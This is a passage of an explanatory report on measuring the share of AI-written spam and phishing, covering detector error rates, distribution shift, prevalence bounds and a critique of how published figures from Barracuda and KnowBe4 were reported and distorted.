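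To imitate concept shift, the researchers moved the cutoff between unfavourable and favourable reviews. For example, an estimator might be trained with two or more stars counted as favourable, then tested on samples where only five stars counted. All six methods got worse as the training and test cutoffs moved apart. In one variant, the error from averaging scores shrank from about 15 points because the concept shift pushed the estimate in the right direction. The researchers call such improvements accidental.

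New language models are a harder case than any of these experiments. Moving the line changed the labels but not the reviews, whereas a new model also changes how the emails look. The paper's example is a virus that mutates and causes different symptoms. González and colleagues left such cases out because nothing would stay constant between the training data and the new data, making the problem "essentially unlearnable".

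Some later work addresses covariate shift in special settings. For example, *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) adapts methods like histogram matching to network data. However, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* notes that estimating shares under covariate or concept shift often requires extra assumptions or knowledge of the subject. González and colleagues also say that there is no general way to tell which kind of shift is present.

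### A false trend

Suppose 40% of scam emails are AI-assisted all year and the false-positive rate stays at 3%. Halfway through the year, scammers switch to a model that the detector recognises less well, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. The flag rate starts at

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 37.8%

and falls to

0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 25.8%

An analyst who still uses the old sensitivity would calculate (0.258 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 26%. AI's share would seem to have fallen by a third, although it hadn't changed.

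| | True share | Sensitivity | Flag rate | Share after the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the year | 40% | 90% | 37.8% | 40% |
| Second half, new model | 40% | 60% | 25.8% | 26% |
| Second half, if AI use had really fallen | 26% | 90% | 25.8% | 26% |

The last two rows have the same flag rate, so collecting more emails wouldn't help the analyst tell them apart. The flag rate gives one equation with two unknowns, the share and the sensitivity.

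In general, if sensitivity changes from s to s′ and the false-positive rate stays at f, the old correction multiplies the true share by

(s′ − f) / (s − f)

In the example this is 0.57/0.87, or 0.66. The estimate can also be too high. If the vendor raised the detector's sensitivity from 60% to 90% and an analyst kept using 60%, the estimate of AI's share would jump from 40% to 61%.

Looking at the scores instead of the flags may not help. Suppose scammers rewrote just over a third of their AI-assisted emails so that they scored exactly like human-written ones. Sensitivity would fall to 60%, and the histogram of scores would be identical to that of a mix in which 26% of emails were AI-assisted.

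### New language models

A new model can lower sensitivity even more than this. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS, published between 2009 and 2018. They had each one rewritten by 23 versions of language models that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. They then trained detectors on the rewrites and set every threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

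Detectors typically caught 99.9% of rewrites by the model version they were trained on. But a new version's text usually arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it. For 18 of 20 new versions, detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

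Sensitivity therefore fell suddenly at a few releases rather than declining steadily as models got newer. *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of human and AI text for testing detectors, also found no evidence that newer models are harder to detect. One of its detectors did better on newer models, probably because the detector was trained on few texts from small, older ones. Geng and Poibeau, however, cite research in which detectors flagged text from older and smaller models more easily. A model's age seems to matter less than how similar its text is to the detector's training data.

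Detectors trained on new models can also fail on old ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. Updating a detector could therefore make it miss more emails from scammers who still use an old model.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. A single detector trained on a mixture of all their rewrites flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors and flagging an abstract if any of them did caught nearly all the rewrites, but also flagged 12% of human abstracts. The single detector would be better for an analyst who expects a low share of AI text, because false positives then matter more than misses.

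The commercial detector Pangram 3.3.2 had a similar weakness. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. If 40% of the abstracts in a sample were AI rewrites and every author switched from GPT-5 to Muse-Glimmer, Pangram's flag rate would fall from 37% to 8%. The detector also missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences but only 26.5% in the social sciences, so a change in topics could also create a false trend. These rates come from scientific abstracts rewritten with one set of prompts, and the rates for scams could be quite different.

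### Rewritten output

Abusers can also rewrite a model's output to make it harder to detect. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI texts that had been rewritten to seem human. If 40% of a sample were AI-assisted, a detector with 4% sensitivity would flag only 1.6% of the sample, plus any false positives. The gap between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate would be at most four percentage points, so the corrected estimate would be almost useless.

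That 4% is better treated as a worst case than as a typical sensitivity, because not every scammer rewrites the output. If scammers rewrote a fifth of AI-assisted emails, and the detector caught 4% of those and 90% of the rest, its overall sensitivity would be 73%. An analyst who assumed 90% would underestimate AI's share by about a fifth.

Better detectors can recover some of the detections lost to editing. In the experiment where Li and colleagues replaced random portions of AI text with human writing, Binoculars' detection rate rose by 27 percentage points after they limited how much any single word could affect its score.

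Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of text, that detection becomes impossible when editing replaces enough of the words. The share that must be replaced depends on how closely the language model resembles some human writer. If the model never makes a word more than 1.5 times as likely as that writer would, the right changes to a third of the words could make its text statistically identical to the writer's, so no detector could tell them apart. If the limit were 1.1 times, changing about 9% of the words could be enough.

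### Human style drift and ageing control text

False-positive rates could rise if people begin to write more like language models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", suddenly became more common after its release. The analysis estimated how usage would have changed without ChatGPT and attributed the rise to ChatGPT.

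Speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted words associated with AI, because these words may be more common in writing only because models wrote more of it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that such words became more common in news articles while similar comparison words did not, but either people's adoption of the words or models' writing could explain this. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a rise in unscripted speech. It cautions that language models may only have amplified an existing trend, and that proving they caused it would require following individual speakers over time.

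These studies measured word use, not false-positive rates, so they don't show how much the drift affects detectors. Park and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from manuscripts by non-native English speakers. Professional editing lowered the average score from the MAGE detector by 0.130 for manuscripts from before ChatGPT, but by only 0.031 for those from 2023 to 2025. Park and colleagues suggest that people's writing now has more of the features that detectors learn from. But some of the later authors may have used a language model before sending their manuscripts to the editor.

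Control text also becomes less representative with age because scams and their templates change, even if language models have no influence on human writers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the scientific abstracts from 2013–2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The paper doesn't count these later flags as false positives, since the abstracts' writers could have used AI. These results show only that Pangram's false-positive rate on recent abstracts is probably between 0% and 14.9%.

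A detector might also be less likely to mislabel old human text than recent human text. If all the human text in its training data was old and all the AI text was recent, it could learn to treat old dates and topics as signs of human authorship. Its false-positive rate, measured on the control period, would then be too low. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well language models identify a text's author, tested whether dates affected the models' predictions by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. The predictions didn't change. An analyst could do the same with old scam emails, and also update the names of companies and products.

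If the control period covers several years, the analyst can check whether the false-positive rate was already changing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports a detection rate for each year of submissions. A stable rate gives some reason to use it for later text, while a rising one suggests that false positives are now more common than the control-period average. The web study by Visokay and colleagues allowed for one such change with its drift prior.

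### Bounds on the share

An analyst who can't determine the current error rates can often still give a plausible range for each. Suppose the detector flags 30% of a sample, its sensitivity is between 60% and 90%, and its false-positive rate is between 1% and 8%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives these shares at the ends of the ranges:

| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
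| Sensitivity 60% | 49% | 42% |
| Sensitivity 90% | 33% | 27% |

AI's share is therefore between 27% and 49%. As long as the flag rate is between the two error rates, the estimate falls as either error rate rises, so the extremes are always at opposite corners of the table. These bounds don't include sampling error. With 10,000 independent emails, the 95% interval for the flag rate is 29.1% to 30.9%, which widens the bounds to about 26% and 51%.

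The bounds can be narrower if the two error rates depend on each other. Suppose the analyst is unsure only whether the emails are mostly long or mostly short. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on long emails, and rates of 60% and 8% on short ones. If AI's share is the same at both lengths, it must be between 33% and 42% for any mix of the two. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that ignoring this kind of link between a medical test's error rates makes the bounds on prevalence wider than necessary.

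*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applied a similar approach to early coronavirus data. Its bounds were narrow enough to contradict some of the more extreme claims about how many people had been infected. The paper recommends starting from limits on the test's sensitivity. But for AI text, sensitivity is usually the less certain of the two rates, so a lower limit on AI's share that doesn't depend on sensitivity is useful.

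Let p be AI's share, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Since the sensitivity can't exceed 100%,

flag rate = s·p + f·(1 − p) ≤ p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p ≥ (flag rate − f) / (1 − f)

This is the same formula as the lower limit based on marker words. If the detector flags 30% of emails and its false-positive rate is at most 8%, then at least (0.30 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or about 24%, of the emails are AI-assisted, no matter how many the detector misses.

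There is no comparable upper limit. If the detector caught only 30% of AI-assisted emails, a flag rate of 30% would be consistent with every email being AI-assisted. An analyst therefore needs evidence about sensitivity to claim that AI's share is below some figure.

Bounds would have prevented the mistake in the false-trend example. With a false-positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity between 60% and 90%, they would be:

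| | Flag rate | Lower limit without using sensitivity | Bounds using sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the year | 37.8% | 36% | 40% to 61% |
| Second half | 25.8% | 24% | 26% to 40% |

The true share of 40% lies within both sets of bounds, so the analyst can't conclude that AI use fell. The lower limit drops from 36% to 24% only because the detector found less AI text.

### Why low shares are fragile

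Estimates of low shares depend especially heavily on the false-positive rate. In the example with 10,000 scam emails, the detector flagged 6.5%. The table compares that sample with one where it flagged 30%, assuming 80% sensitivity in both.

| False-positive rate | Estimated share at a 6.5% flag rate | Estimated share at a 30% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.5% | 35% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 33% |
| 6.5% | 0% | 32% |

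If the analyst measured a false-positive rate of 5% but the current rate is 3%, AI's share is more than twice the estimate. If the current rate is 6.5%, the detector's results provide no evidence of AI text. The same changes make little difference when the detector flags 30% of emails.

Before reporting a low share, an analyst should ask whether the false-positive rate could have risen as high as the flag rate. In the scam email example, a rise of only 1.5 percentage points would be enough, and a few new templates could cause it.

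### Checks for a shift

The most direct check is to test the detector on text from each important new model. The analyst could build the test set as described earlier, using the same prompts and the same set of old scams for every model. The analyst should also keep texts from older models in the set, because an updated detector may miss them.

Comparing vocabularies can show which models to test first. For each pair of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno measured the difference between the word frequencies in the two versions' rewrites. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when there are no words in common. The larger the divergence, the less well a detector trained on one version worked on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, which caused the two largest drops in detection, also differed most from their companies'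 earlier versions. An analyst can calculate the divergence from sample texts as soon as a model comes out, before any labelled scams from it are available.

The detector can also change. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it. An analyst who rescored the same archive of old emails every month would notice a change in the detector's behaviour. After an update, the analyst should measure both error rates again and rescore earlier samples, so that the whole trend comes from one version.

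Running a second detector can reveal a shift that affects only one of the two. In the false-trend example, suppose a second detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the new model doesn't affect either. It would flag 29.2% of emails in each half of the year. Its corrected share would stay at 40%, while the first detector's fell to 26%. At least one detector's error rates must have changed, and the test set for the new model could show which.

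Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence, because they may miss the same emails. Comparing a detector with another one also doesn't measure its accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text* compared five detectors on 1,000 news and opinion articles from November 10–11, 2026, published after all five detectors were released. The comparison used Pangram 4.1's labels (188 AI and 812 human) as the reference, so a correct answer would count as an error wherever Pangram 4.1 was wrong.

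To check for a rise in false positives, the analyst needs recent text that people definitely wrote. The same study included 50 human-written stories published between October 1 and 16, 2026, after the two language models it tested had finished training. The models identified the authors of these and 150 recent AI-assisted stories about as well as those of the study's other fiction. But 50 texts are too few to rule out a moderate rise in false positives. By the rule of three, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to 6%. An analyst studying scams could get recent human text from supervised volunteers, as described earlier.

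As explained earlier, a flag rate outside the possible range can also reveal a problem. This check is more useful for individual months and types of scam than for the whole sample. If a detector's measured false-positive rate was 3% on old lottery scams, but it flags only 1.5% of 10,000 independent new ones, the old rate is almost certainly too high for current lottery scams. A flag rate above the measured sensitivity would suggest that the sensitivity or the false-positive rate has risen.

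Finally, the analyst can test whether any mix of the human and AI test texts could have produced the sample's scores. Vaz and colleagues developed a formal version of this test:

1. Find the mix of the two score distributions that is closest to the sample's, and record the remaining distance.
2. Use the test texts and the estimated share to simulate many new sets of human, AI and sample scores in which the error rates haven't changed.
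3. Repeat the first step on each simulated set.

If the real distance is larger than almost all the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain it, so at least one kind of text probably scores differently now.

The test can miss even a severe shift. Vaz and colleagues give an example in which the negative items change until they have the same scores as the positive ones. If human-written emails came to score exactly like AI-assisted ones, the sample would perfectly match a mix that is 100% AI-assisted, whatever the true share, and the test would not detect the shift.

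When a check finds a shift, the analyst should measure the error rates again on new texts, or widen the bounds if that isn't possible. Verifying the origin of a random subsample of emails would be better.

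## Checking the published figures for spam and phishing

Three figures dominate discussion of AI in malicious email: 51% of spam, 14% of business email compromise and more than 80% of phishing. The first two come from researchers who tested their detectors on old human-written emails and new AI-written ones. The phishing figure comes from a security company that does not explain in its reports how it got the number. News sites and official bodies have repeated these figures, often changing what the figures refer to.

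### Questions to ask about any figure

Readers can check a published figure by looking for the answers to eight questions, and authors should publish those answers.

1. Which texts does the figure describe? The author should give the dates, the languages, and the filter or reporting system that supplied the texts.
2. Is it a share of messages, campaigns, senders or money?
3. What counts as AI? The definition should cover light editing and translation, and should state whether AI-made images or code count.
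4. Which detector did the author use, in which version and with what threshold?
5. What texts did the author use to measure the detector's error rates, and how many were there?
6. Is the figure a raw flag rate or a corrected share?
7. How wide is the interval, and does it allow for uncertain error rates and repeated templates?
8. How much would the figure change if the error rates had shifted?

Readers can redo the basic calculation from six counts. Suppose a company reports that its detector flagged 5,100 of 10,000 spam emails, 20 of 2,000 human-written emails from the control period, and 900 of 1,000 AI-assisted test emails. The false-positive rate is 1% and the sensitivity is 90%, so the corrected share is 56%, with an interval of about 55% to 58% if the emails are independent. Readers could not calculate any of this if the company published only "51% of spam".

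### Half of spam and a seventh of business email compromise

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had detected. They estimated that language models generated at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise in their data as of April 2025. In business email compromise, a scammer typically emails a senior employee, such as a finance chief, to ask for a wire transfer.

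The researchers calibrated each of three detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people almost certainly wrote, and on a varied set of AI emails they generated themselves. They based their estimates on the most precise detector, but all three showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT came out, especially in spam.

This is a good design because the old emails came through the same company as the new ones, which makes them a much better control sample than essays or news articles. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the data begin in February 2022, about ten months before ChatGPT's release. A few of the control emails might have been AI-written, but that would only make the estimates slightly too low, which is tolerable in a study that claims only a minimum.

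The rise after ChatGPT is the most reliable result. False positives alone could explain it only if the most precise detector went from rarely flagging human-written spam to flagging about half of it. People may have picked up some of the language models' vocabulary, but a change that large is very unlikely. However, the rise could look steeper than it was if Barracuda got better at catching AI-written spam.

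The paper's abstract leaves several of the eight questions unanswered. It doesn't name the detectors or give their thresholds, error rates or intervals. "Most precise" probably means that the largest share of the detector's flags were correct, which doesn't reveal its false-positive rate. The abstract also doesn't give the other two detectors' estimates, which would show how much the result depends on the choice of detector.

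The uncertainty in the 51% figure also depends on the number of spam emails from April 2025. If there were 5,000 independent emails, the sampling error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, so AI may or may not have written most of the spam. But spam emails are often not independent. Barracuda shows two flagged examples that look like reworded versions of the same message, and Hao and colleagues found that attackers use language models to produce multiple versions of an email. If the 5,000 emails carried as much information as 500 independent ones, the margin would be 4.4 points. AI's share of campaigns could also be much lower than its share of emails.

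Barracuda reports that the AI-generated emails were more formal, sophisticated and grammatical than the human-written ones. Some of this difference may come from the detector. Detectors tend to flag smooth, formal prose, so they are more likely to mislabel AI-written emails that contain deliberate mistakes and human emails that are well written. The comparison therefore can't show by itself how much language models improve attackers' writing. Comparing emails from the same sender before and after they adopted a model would be more convincing.

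### Why "at least" is the right form of claim

A detector with few false positives can give a minimum for the share of spam that involves AI, even if it misses a lot of AI text. Hao and colleagues found that attackers use language models to "polish" emails, and detectors often miss light editing, so the detector probably misses some AI-assisted spam. If it caught 70% of AI-assisted spam and had no false positives, a flag rate of 51% would mean a true share of 73%.

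The minimum does depend on the false-positive rate. The abstract doesn't make clear whether the 51% and 14% are raw flag rates, but if they are, the lower-limit formula given earlier produces these results:

| False-positive rate | Minimum AI share of spam (51% flagged) | Minimum AI share of business email compromise (14% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 13.1% |
| 2% | 50.0% | 12.2% |
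| 5% | 48.4% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 45.6% | 4.4% |

The spam figure is robust to false positives. Even with a false-positive rate of 10%, it would be at least about 46%. The figure for business email compromise is less robust, because the same rate would cut it by more than two thirds.

Whether AI wrote most of the spam is less certain, because 51% is only just over half. Ignoring sampling error, AI's true share is above half as long as the false-positive rate is less than two percentage points higher than the miss rate. For example, if the detector missed 10% of AI-assisted spam, the true share would be above half as long as it wrongly flagged less than 12% of human-written spam. The detector probably meets this condition, because the researchers chose it for its precision and it must miss some edited emails.

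"At least" applies only to the emails in the study. An AI share of 51% in Barracuda's collection would correspond to 34% of all spam sent to its customers if Barracuda were twice as likely to catch AI-assisted spam as other spam, and to 68% if it were half as likely. Barracuda notes that most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

A minimum also can't show that AI use is rare. According to Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers*, the researchers think people still write the "vast majority" of business email compromise, a statement CybersecAsia attributes to Asaf Cidon, who co-wrote the study. He may be right, but the 14% doesn't establish it. To conclude that AI's share is below 20%, the researchers would need evidence that the detector catches at least 70% of AI-assisted emails of this kind,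 assuming no false positives.

### Is AI really more common in spam?

If the published figures are flag rates, the detector flagged spam more than three and a half times as often as business email compromise. Different error rates for the two kinds of email could explain part of that gap, but probably not all.

False positives are unlikely to explain the gap between the two flag rates. Suppose AI's true share were 14% for both kinds of email, and the detector caught every AI-written one. To flag 51% of all spam, it would then have to wrongly flag 43% of human-written spam. The researchers would have seen such a high rate in the spam from 2022, unless human-written spam changed greatly afterwards.

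Missed detections are a more plausible explanation. Scammers who target one finance chief may edit a model's draft more carefully than spammers who send thousands of adverts. If the detector made no false positives and caught 90% of AI-assisted spam, AI's share of spam would be 57%. AI's share of business email compromise would be the same if the detector caught only 25% of the AI-assisted emails in that category.

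That would be an unusually large difference in sensitivity. In the web study described earlier, Binoculars' sensitivity varied by a factor of two between English sources. If the detector still caught 90% of AI-generated spam but only 45% of AI-generated business email compromise, AI's share would be 57% of spam and 31% of business email compromise. AI would still be more common in spam, but the gap would be 26 percentage points instead of 37.

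The AI emails that Hao and colleagues generated could help settle this if they include enough of each kind. The most useful figures would be the detector's sensitivity to fully generated and to lightly edited emails, reported separately for spam and business email compromise. Barracuda's filters could still distort the comparison if they catch AI-assisted spam more easily than AI-assisted business email compromise.

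### KnowBe4's 82.6% and 86%

KnowBe4, which sells security training and email filtering, gives much higher figures. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) puts the share of phishing emails that "utilized AI" at 82.6% between September 15, 2024 and February 14, 2025. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026), published in April, puts the share at 85.76% of attacks over the previous six months, which a KnowBe4 press release (2026) rounds to 86%.

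Both reports state that their data come from the company's own products unless noted. In discussing AI use, neither report names a detector, defines what counts as AI, or gives the number of emails, the error rates or an uncertainty interval. Without a false-positive rate, readers can't work out even a minimum share.

The collection could differ considerably from phishing in general. KnowBe4 describes its Defend product as catching attacks that get past both email services' built-in security and separate email gateways. If AI helps emails get past those filters, emails made with AI will be overrepresented in what Defend finds.

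The definition of AI use seems very broad. The 2026 report describes attacks as using AI "in some form" in one place and as "AI driven" in another. It discusses AI's role in writing emails, but also in researching targets, cloning voices, writing malware and creating attachments. The 2025 report describes an attack whose attachment contained AI-generated filler text to confuse security scanners. If such an attachment counts as AI use, the 82.6% could include phishing emails written entirely by a person.

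Some of the features that KnowBe4 associates with AI don't require it. Its 2026 report lists addressing the recipient by name and matching a company's branding among the techniques in AI-scaled attacks, but an ordinary mail-merge program can do both. KnowBe4 also associates AI with "polymorphic" campaigns, in which attackers send many nearly identical emails, but its examples include subject lines that end in random strings of letters and numbers, which a short script could generate.

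The 2025 report shows a strong link between polymorphism and the AI label. For 2024, it gives these percentages:

- 73.8% of all phishing emails showed some use of AI.
- 76.4% of phishing attacks had at least one polymorphic feature.
- 90.9% of polymorphic emails showed some use of AI.

If all three figures describe the same set of emails, polymorphic emails with signs of AI made up 69.4% of the total. Non-polymorphic emails with signs of AI made up only 4.4% of the total, or about 18% of all non-polymorphic emails. Attackers may use AI mainly to produce variations. But the difference between 91% and 18% would also arise if KnowBe4 treated variation itself as a sign of AI, which the report doesn't rule out.

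### Detecting AI in short emails

Jack Chapman, who heads threat intelligence at KnowBe4, has explained why AI-written phishing is hard to count. In the *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2023) from the security company Egress, where he previously held a similar post, he wrote that no person or tool could definitively tell whether a chatbot had written an attack. He explained that detectors often needed at least 250 characters, but 44.9% of phishing emails were shorter than that and another 26.5% were below 500. He concluded that detectors would work unreliably or not at all on 71.4% of attacks.

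Those lengths limit how many phishing emails a text detector could have flagged. A detector that couldn't score the 44.9% of emails below 250 characters could flag at most 55.1% of all phishing emails, and one that couldn't score any below 500 characters could flag at most 28.6%. A figure of 82.6% for all phishing would therefore require longer emails, a detector that works on shorter ones, or evidence other than the text.

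According to KnowBe4, phishing emails averaged 497 characters in 2022 and 1,011 in its 2026 report. A few very long emails can raise the average, so it doesn't show how many are still too short. Some emails have no text to score. The 2026 report describes a group whose tactics include sending emails that are just a clickable image, to defeat filters that read text.

KnowBe4 might have calculated its percentage only for emails with enough text to score. If it could score 55.1% of phishing emails and found AI in 82.6% of those, AI's share of all phishing emails would be between 46% and 90%. This calculation uses email lengths from 2023, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't give limits for 2025.

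The 2026 report also uses the increase in length as evidence that phishing emails now come from a mix of humans and language models. But length is a weak sign of AI, because both people and models can write long or short emails. The averages also don't closely follow KnowBe4's AI figures. The average was 1,058 characters in the 2025 report and 1,011 in the 2026 report, although the reported AI share rose.

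### A trend that depends on the edition

KnowBe4's two reports disagree about 2024:

| Period | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 73.8% | 79.9% |
| September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% | not given |
| All of 2025 | not given | 84% |
| Six months before the 2026 report | not given | 85.76% |

The figure for 2024 rose by 6.1 percentage points from one edition to the next, and the 2026 report doesn't explain why. KnowBe4 may have changed its method, added data from other products or used a different set of emails. The revision is almost twice as large as the increase from 82.6% to 85.76%, so that increase isn't reliable evidence of a trend. The percentages within the 2026 report are better evidence, but only if KnowBe4 calculated all three in the same way.

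The "53.5% YoY increase" that KnowBe4's 2025 report gives next to the 82.6% is also ambiguous. AI's share a year earlier was about 54% if it grew by 53.5% of its earlier value, or about 29% if it grew by 53.5 percentage points. The increase could also refer to the number of AI-assisted emails, in which case readers can't work out the earlier share without knowing how fast phishing grew overall.

KnowBe4 could answer many of these objections by using a control period. Egress published statistics on phishing emails going back to 2020, taken in 2023 from Egress Defend, which is now a KnowBe4 product. If KnowBe4 still has the emails from 2020 and 2021, it could apply its current definition of AI use to them. The 86% figure would be much more credible if the result were close to zero, and much less credible if it were high.

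### How the figures can all be correct

AI can have a role in more than 80% of phishing emails and still have written a much smaller share of their text. The published figures cover different things:

| Question | Hao and colleagues | KnowBe4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts? | Spam and business email compromise that Barracuda detected | Phishing that KnowBe4's products detected |
| Which unit? | Emails | Emails in the 2025 report, attacks in the 2026 report |
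| What counts as AI? | A language model generated the text | AI use "in some form" |
| What kind of figure? | A minimum | A single percentage |
| Tested on known texts? | Yes, on old human-written emails and new AI-written ones | No test described |
| When? | April 2025 | Late 2024 to early 2026 |

Suppose a language model wrote the text of 300 out of 1,000 scam emails. People wrote the text of another 526, but those emails contain an AI-made image, attachment or piece of code. A cautious text detector flags 140 of the 300 and none of the other emails. One company could then correctly report that at least 14% of the emails are AI-written, and another that 82.6% use AI in some form, but neither would report the actual share with AI-written text, which is 30%.

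The kinds of email differ as well. Business email compromise is only one type of phishing, and much spam advertises products without trying to steal passwords or money. AI's share could be 14% in one type of email and 90% in another.

The figures don't contradict each other, but they aren't equally reliable. Hao and colleagues' estimates rest on tests with emails of known origin, so a reader can reason about how errors would affect them. KnowBe4's reports don't give enough information to tell whether its percentages are close to the truth. An analyst who needs a figure for AI-written email should use Hao and colleagues' 51% and 14%, with their dates and the words "at least", and shouldn't average them with KnowBe4's.

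### How the 51% grew

Barracuda, in its own account of the study, was among the first to claim more than the study showed. The study gives a minimum for a particular collection of emails, but Barracuda drops "at least" and concludes that most emails in the average junk folder are probably AI-written. Junk folders may contain different emails from the ones in the study, including newsletters that a filter has mistaken for spam.

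Columbia Engineering goes further and gives the result as 51% of "all spam emails" in April 2025. It also turns the minimum of about 51% into "over 51 percent" in its opening paragraph, a small change that adds precision the study doesn't claim.

Other accounts merge spam with more serious attacks. Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, applies the 51% to "all malicious and spam emails", and the OECD entry mentioned earlier also puts AI's share of all spam and malicious email at over half. But the study found a much lower share, 14%, for business email compromise. If a collection contained only spam with a 51% AI share and business email compromise with a 14% share, the combined share would fall below half once business email compromise exceeded 2.7% of the emails. The OECD page carries a notice that its contents don't represent the organisation's official views,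 but a reader who sees only the name and the percentage could easily mistake the figure for an OECD finding.

The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* makes the strongest claim, that AI generates "almost all of your junk mail". The article itself refers only to a majority. Someone who read only the headline might put the figure at 90% or more, which no measurement in the study supports.

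A later account can restore a detail that an earlier one dropped. Barracuda's (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article again gives the figure as a minimum, stating that language models generated at least half of spam by April 2025. It also keeps the date, without which a reader in late 2026 could mistake a measurement from 20 months earlier for a current one.

### How "some use of AI" became language models

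KnowBe4's figure has changed in a different way, because the original definition was so vague that other writers made it more specific. Security Today's *82 Percent of Phishing Emails Used AI* (2025) keeps the company's wording, "some use of AI", along with the dates and the name of the product that supplied the data. Cyber Daily's *AI-powered phishing attacks rose sharply in the last 6 months* (2025) changes this to emails that "contain AI-generated elements". An email whose sender used AI only to choose victims would fit KnowBe4's wording but not Cyber Daily's.

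*SoK*, the survey of AI-written phishing mentioned earlier, narrows the definition further by describing the 82% as phishing emails that incorporate large language models. KnowBe4's report doesn't establish this, since AI also includes image generators, voice-cloning tools and other software. A researcher who cited the survey could understandably make the mistake of comparing the 82% with Hao and colleagues' 51%.

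The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, instead widened the population that the figure describes. The summary of its 2025 threat report attributes "more than 80 percent" of social engineering worldwide to AI-supported phishing, but the body of the report refers to phishing emails, over a period that matches KnowBe4's. A count of phishing emails would leave out fraudulent phone calls, text messages and face-to-face deception, which are also social engineering, and one company's customers don't represent the whole world.

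The matching period and percentage suggest that ENISA's figure comes from KnowBe4. If so, the two are one measurement, and citing both would falsely suggest independent confirmation. Publication by a public agency wouldn't add any information about the detector or its errors.

Articles can also misstate the period a figure covers. MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* gives the start of KnowBe4's period as September 15, 2004 instead of 2024. Few readers would believe that most phishing over two decades used AI, so this error is easy to spot. A one-year error would be much harder to notice and could make an old figure look new.

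Warnings about detectors can also be misreported. Egress concluded that detectors would be unreliable or useless on 71.4% of phishing attacks because the emails were too short. Verdict (2023) turned this percentage of emails into a percentage of detectors, reporting that nearly 71% of AI detectors fail to detect phishing emails written by chatbots. Someone who read Verdict's figure as a miss rate and assumed a sensitivity of 29% would multiply the estimated AI share by more than three, even though Egress's figure was not an error rate.

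The best protection is to trace a figure to its first publication before using it. An unusual decimal, such as 82.6%, or a period with exact dates can help identify the original. The analyst can then use the original to answer the eight questions and check whether the retelling has changed any of the answers.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies of phishing often examine what AI can do instead of how many attackers use it. The result of *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, could easily be mistaken for a prevalence estimate. The study used language models to write phishing emails based on people's public social media posts. It then used other language models as judges to compare these emails with 6,000 real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group from September 2023 onwards.

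The judges classified 65.6% of the real emails as spear phishing, meaning phishing aimed at a particular target. They found personalisation in only 8.6% of these, compared with 75–92% of the emails the researchers generated. They rated the language as natural in 51% of the real spear-phishing emails.

This does not show that few real attackers use AI, because a model given only a short instruction and no information about the recipient will write a generic email. The paper attributes its emails' advantage mainly to the social media information, not to the models' fluency, and acknowledges that some of the real emails may already have been AI-assisted. The 51% for natural language is also unrelated to the 51% for spam, since people can write natural English and a scammer can ask a model for awkward English.

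The comparison gives a reason to be careful with KnowBe4's account of AI-driven phishing. KnowBe4 argues that AI makes it much easier to produce heavily personalised phishing on a massive scale. If most phishing already used AI in that way, we might expect more than 8.6% of the real spear-phishing emails to show personalisation. This is only weak evidence, because the emails come from different collections and the judges may have used a stricter standard than KnowBe4. It is still compatible with AI being common in phishing but used mostly for simpler work, such as correcting grammar or rewording a template.

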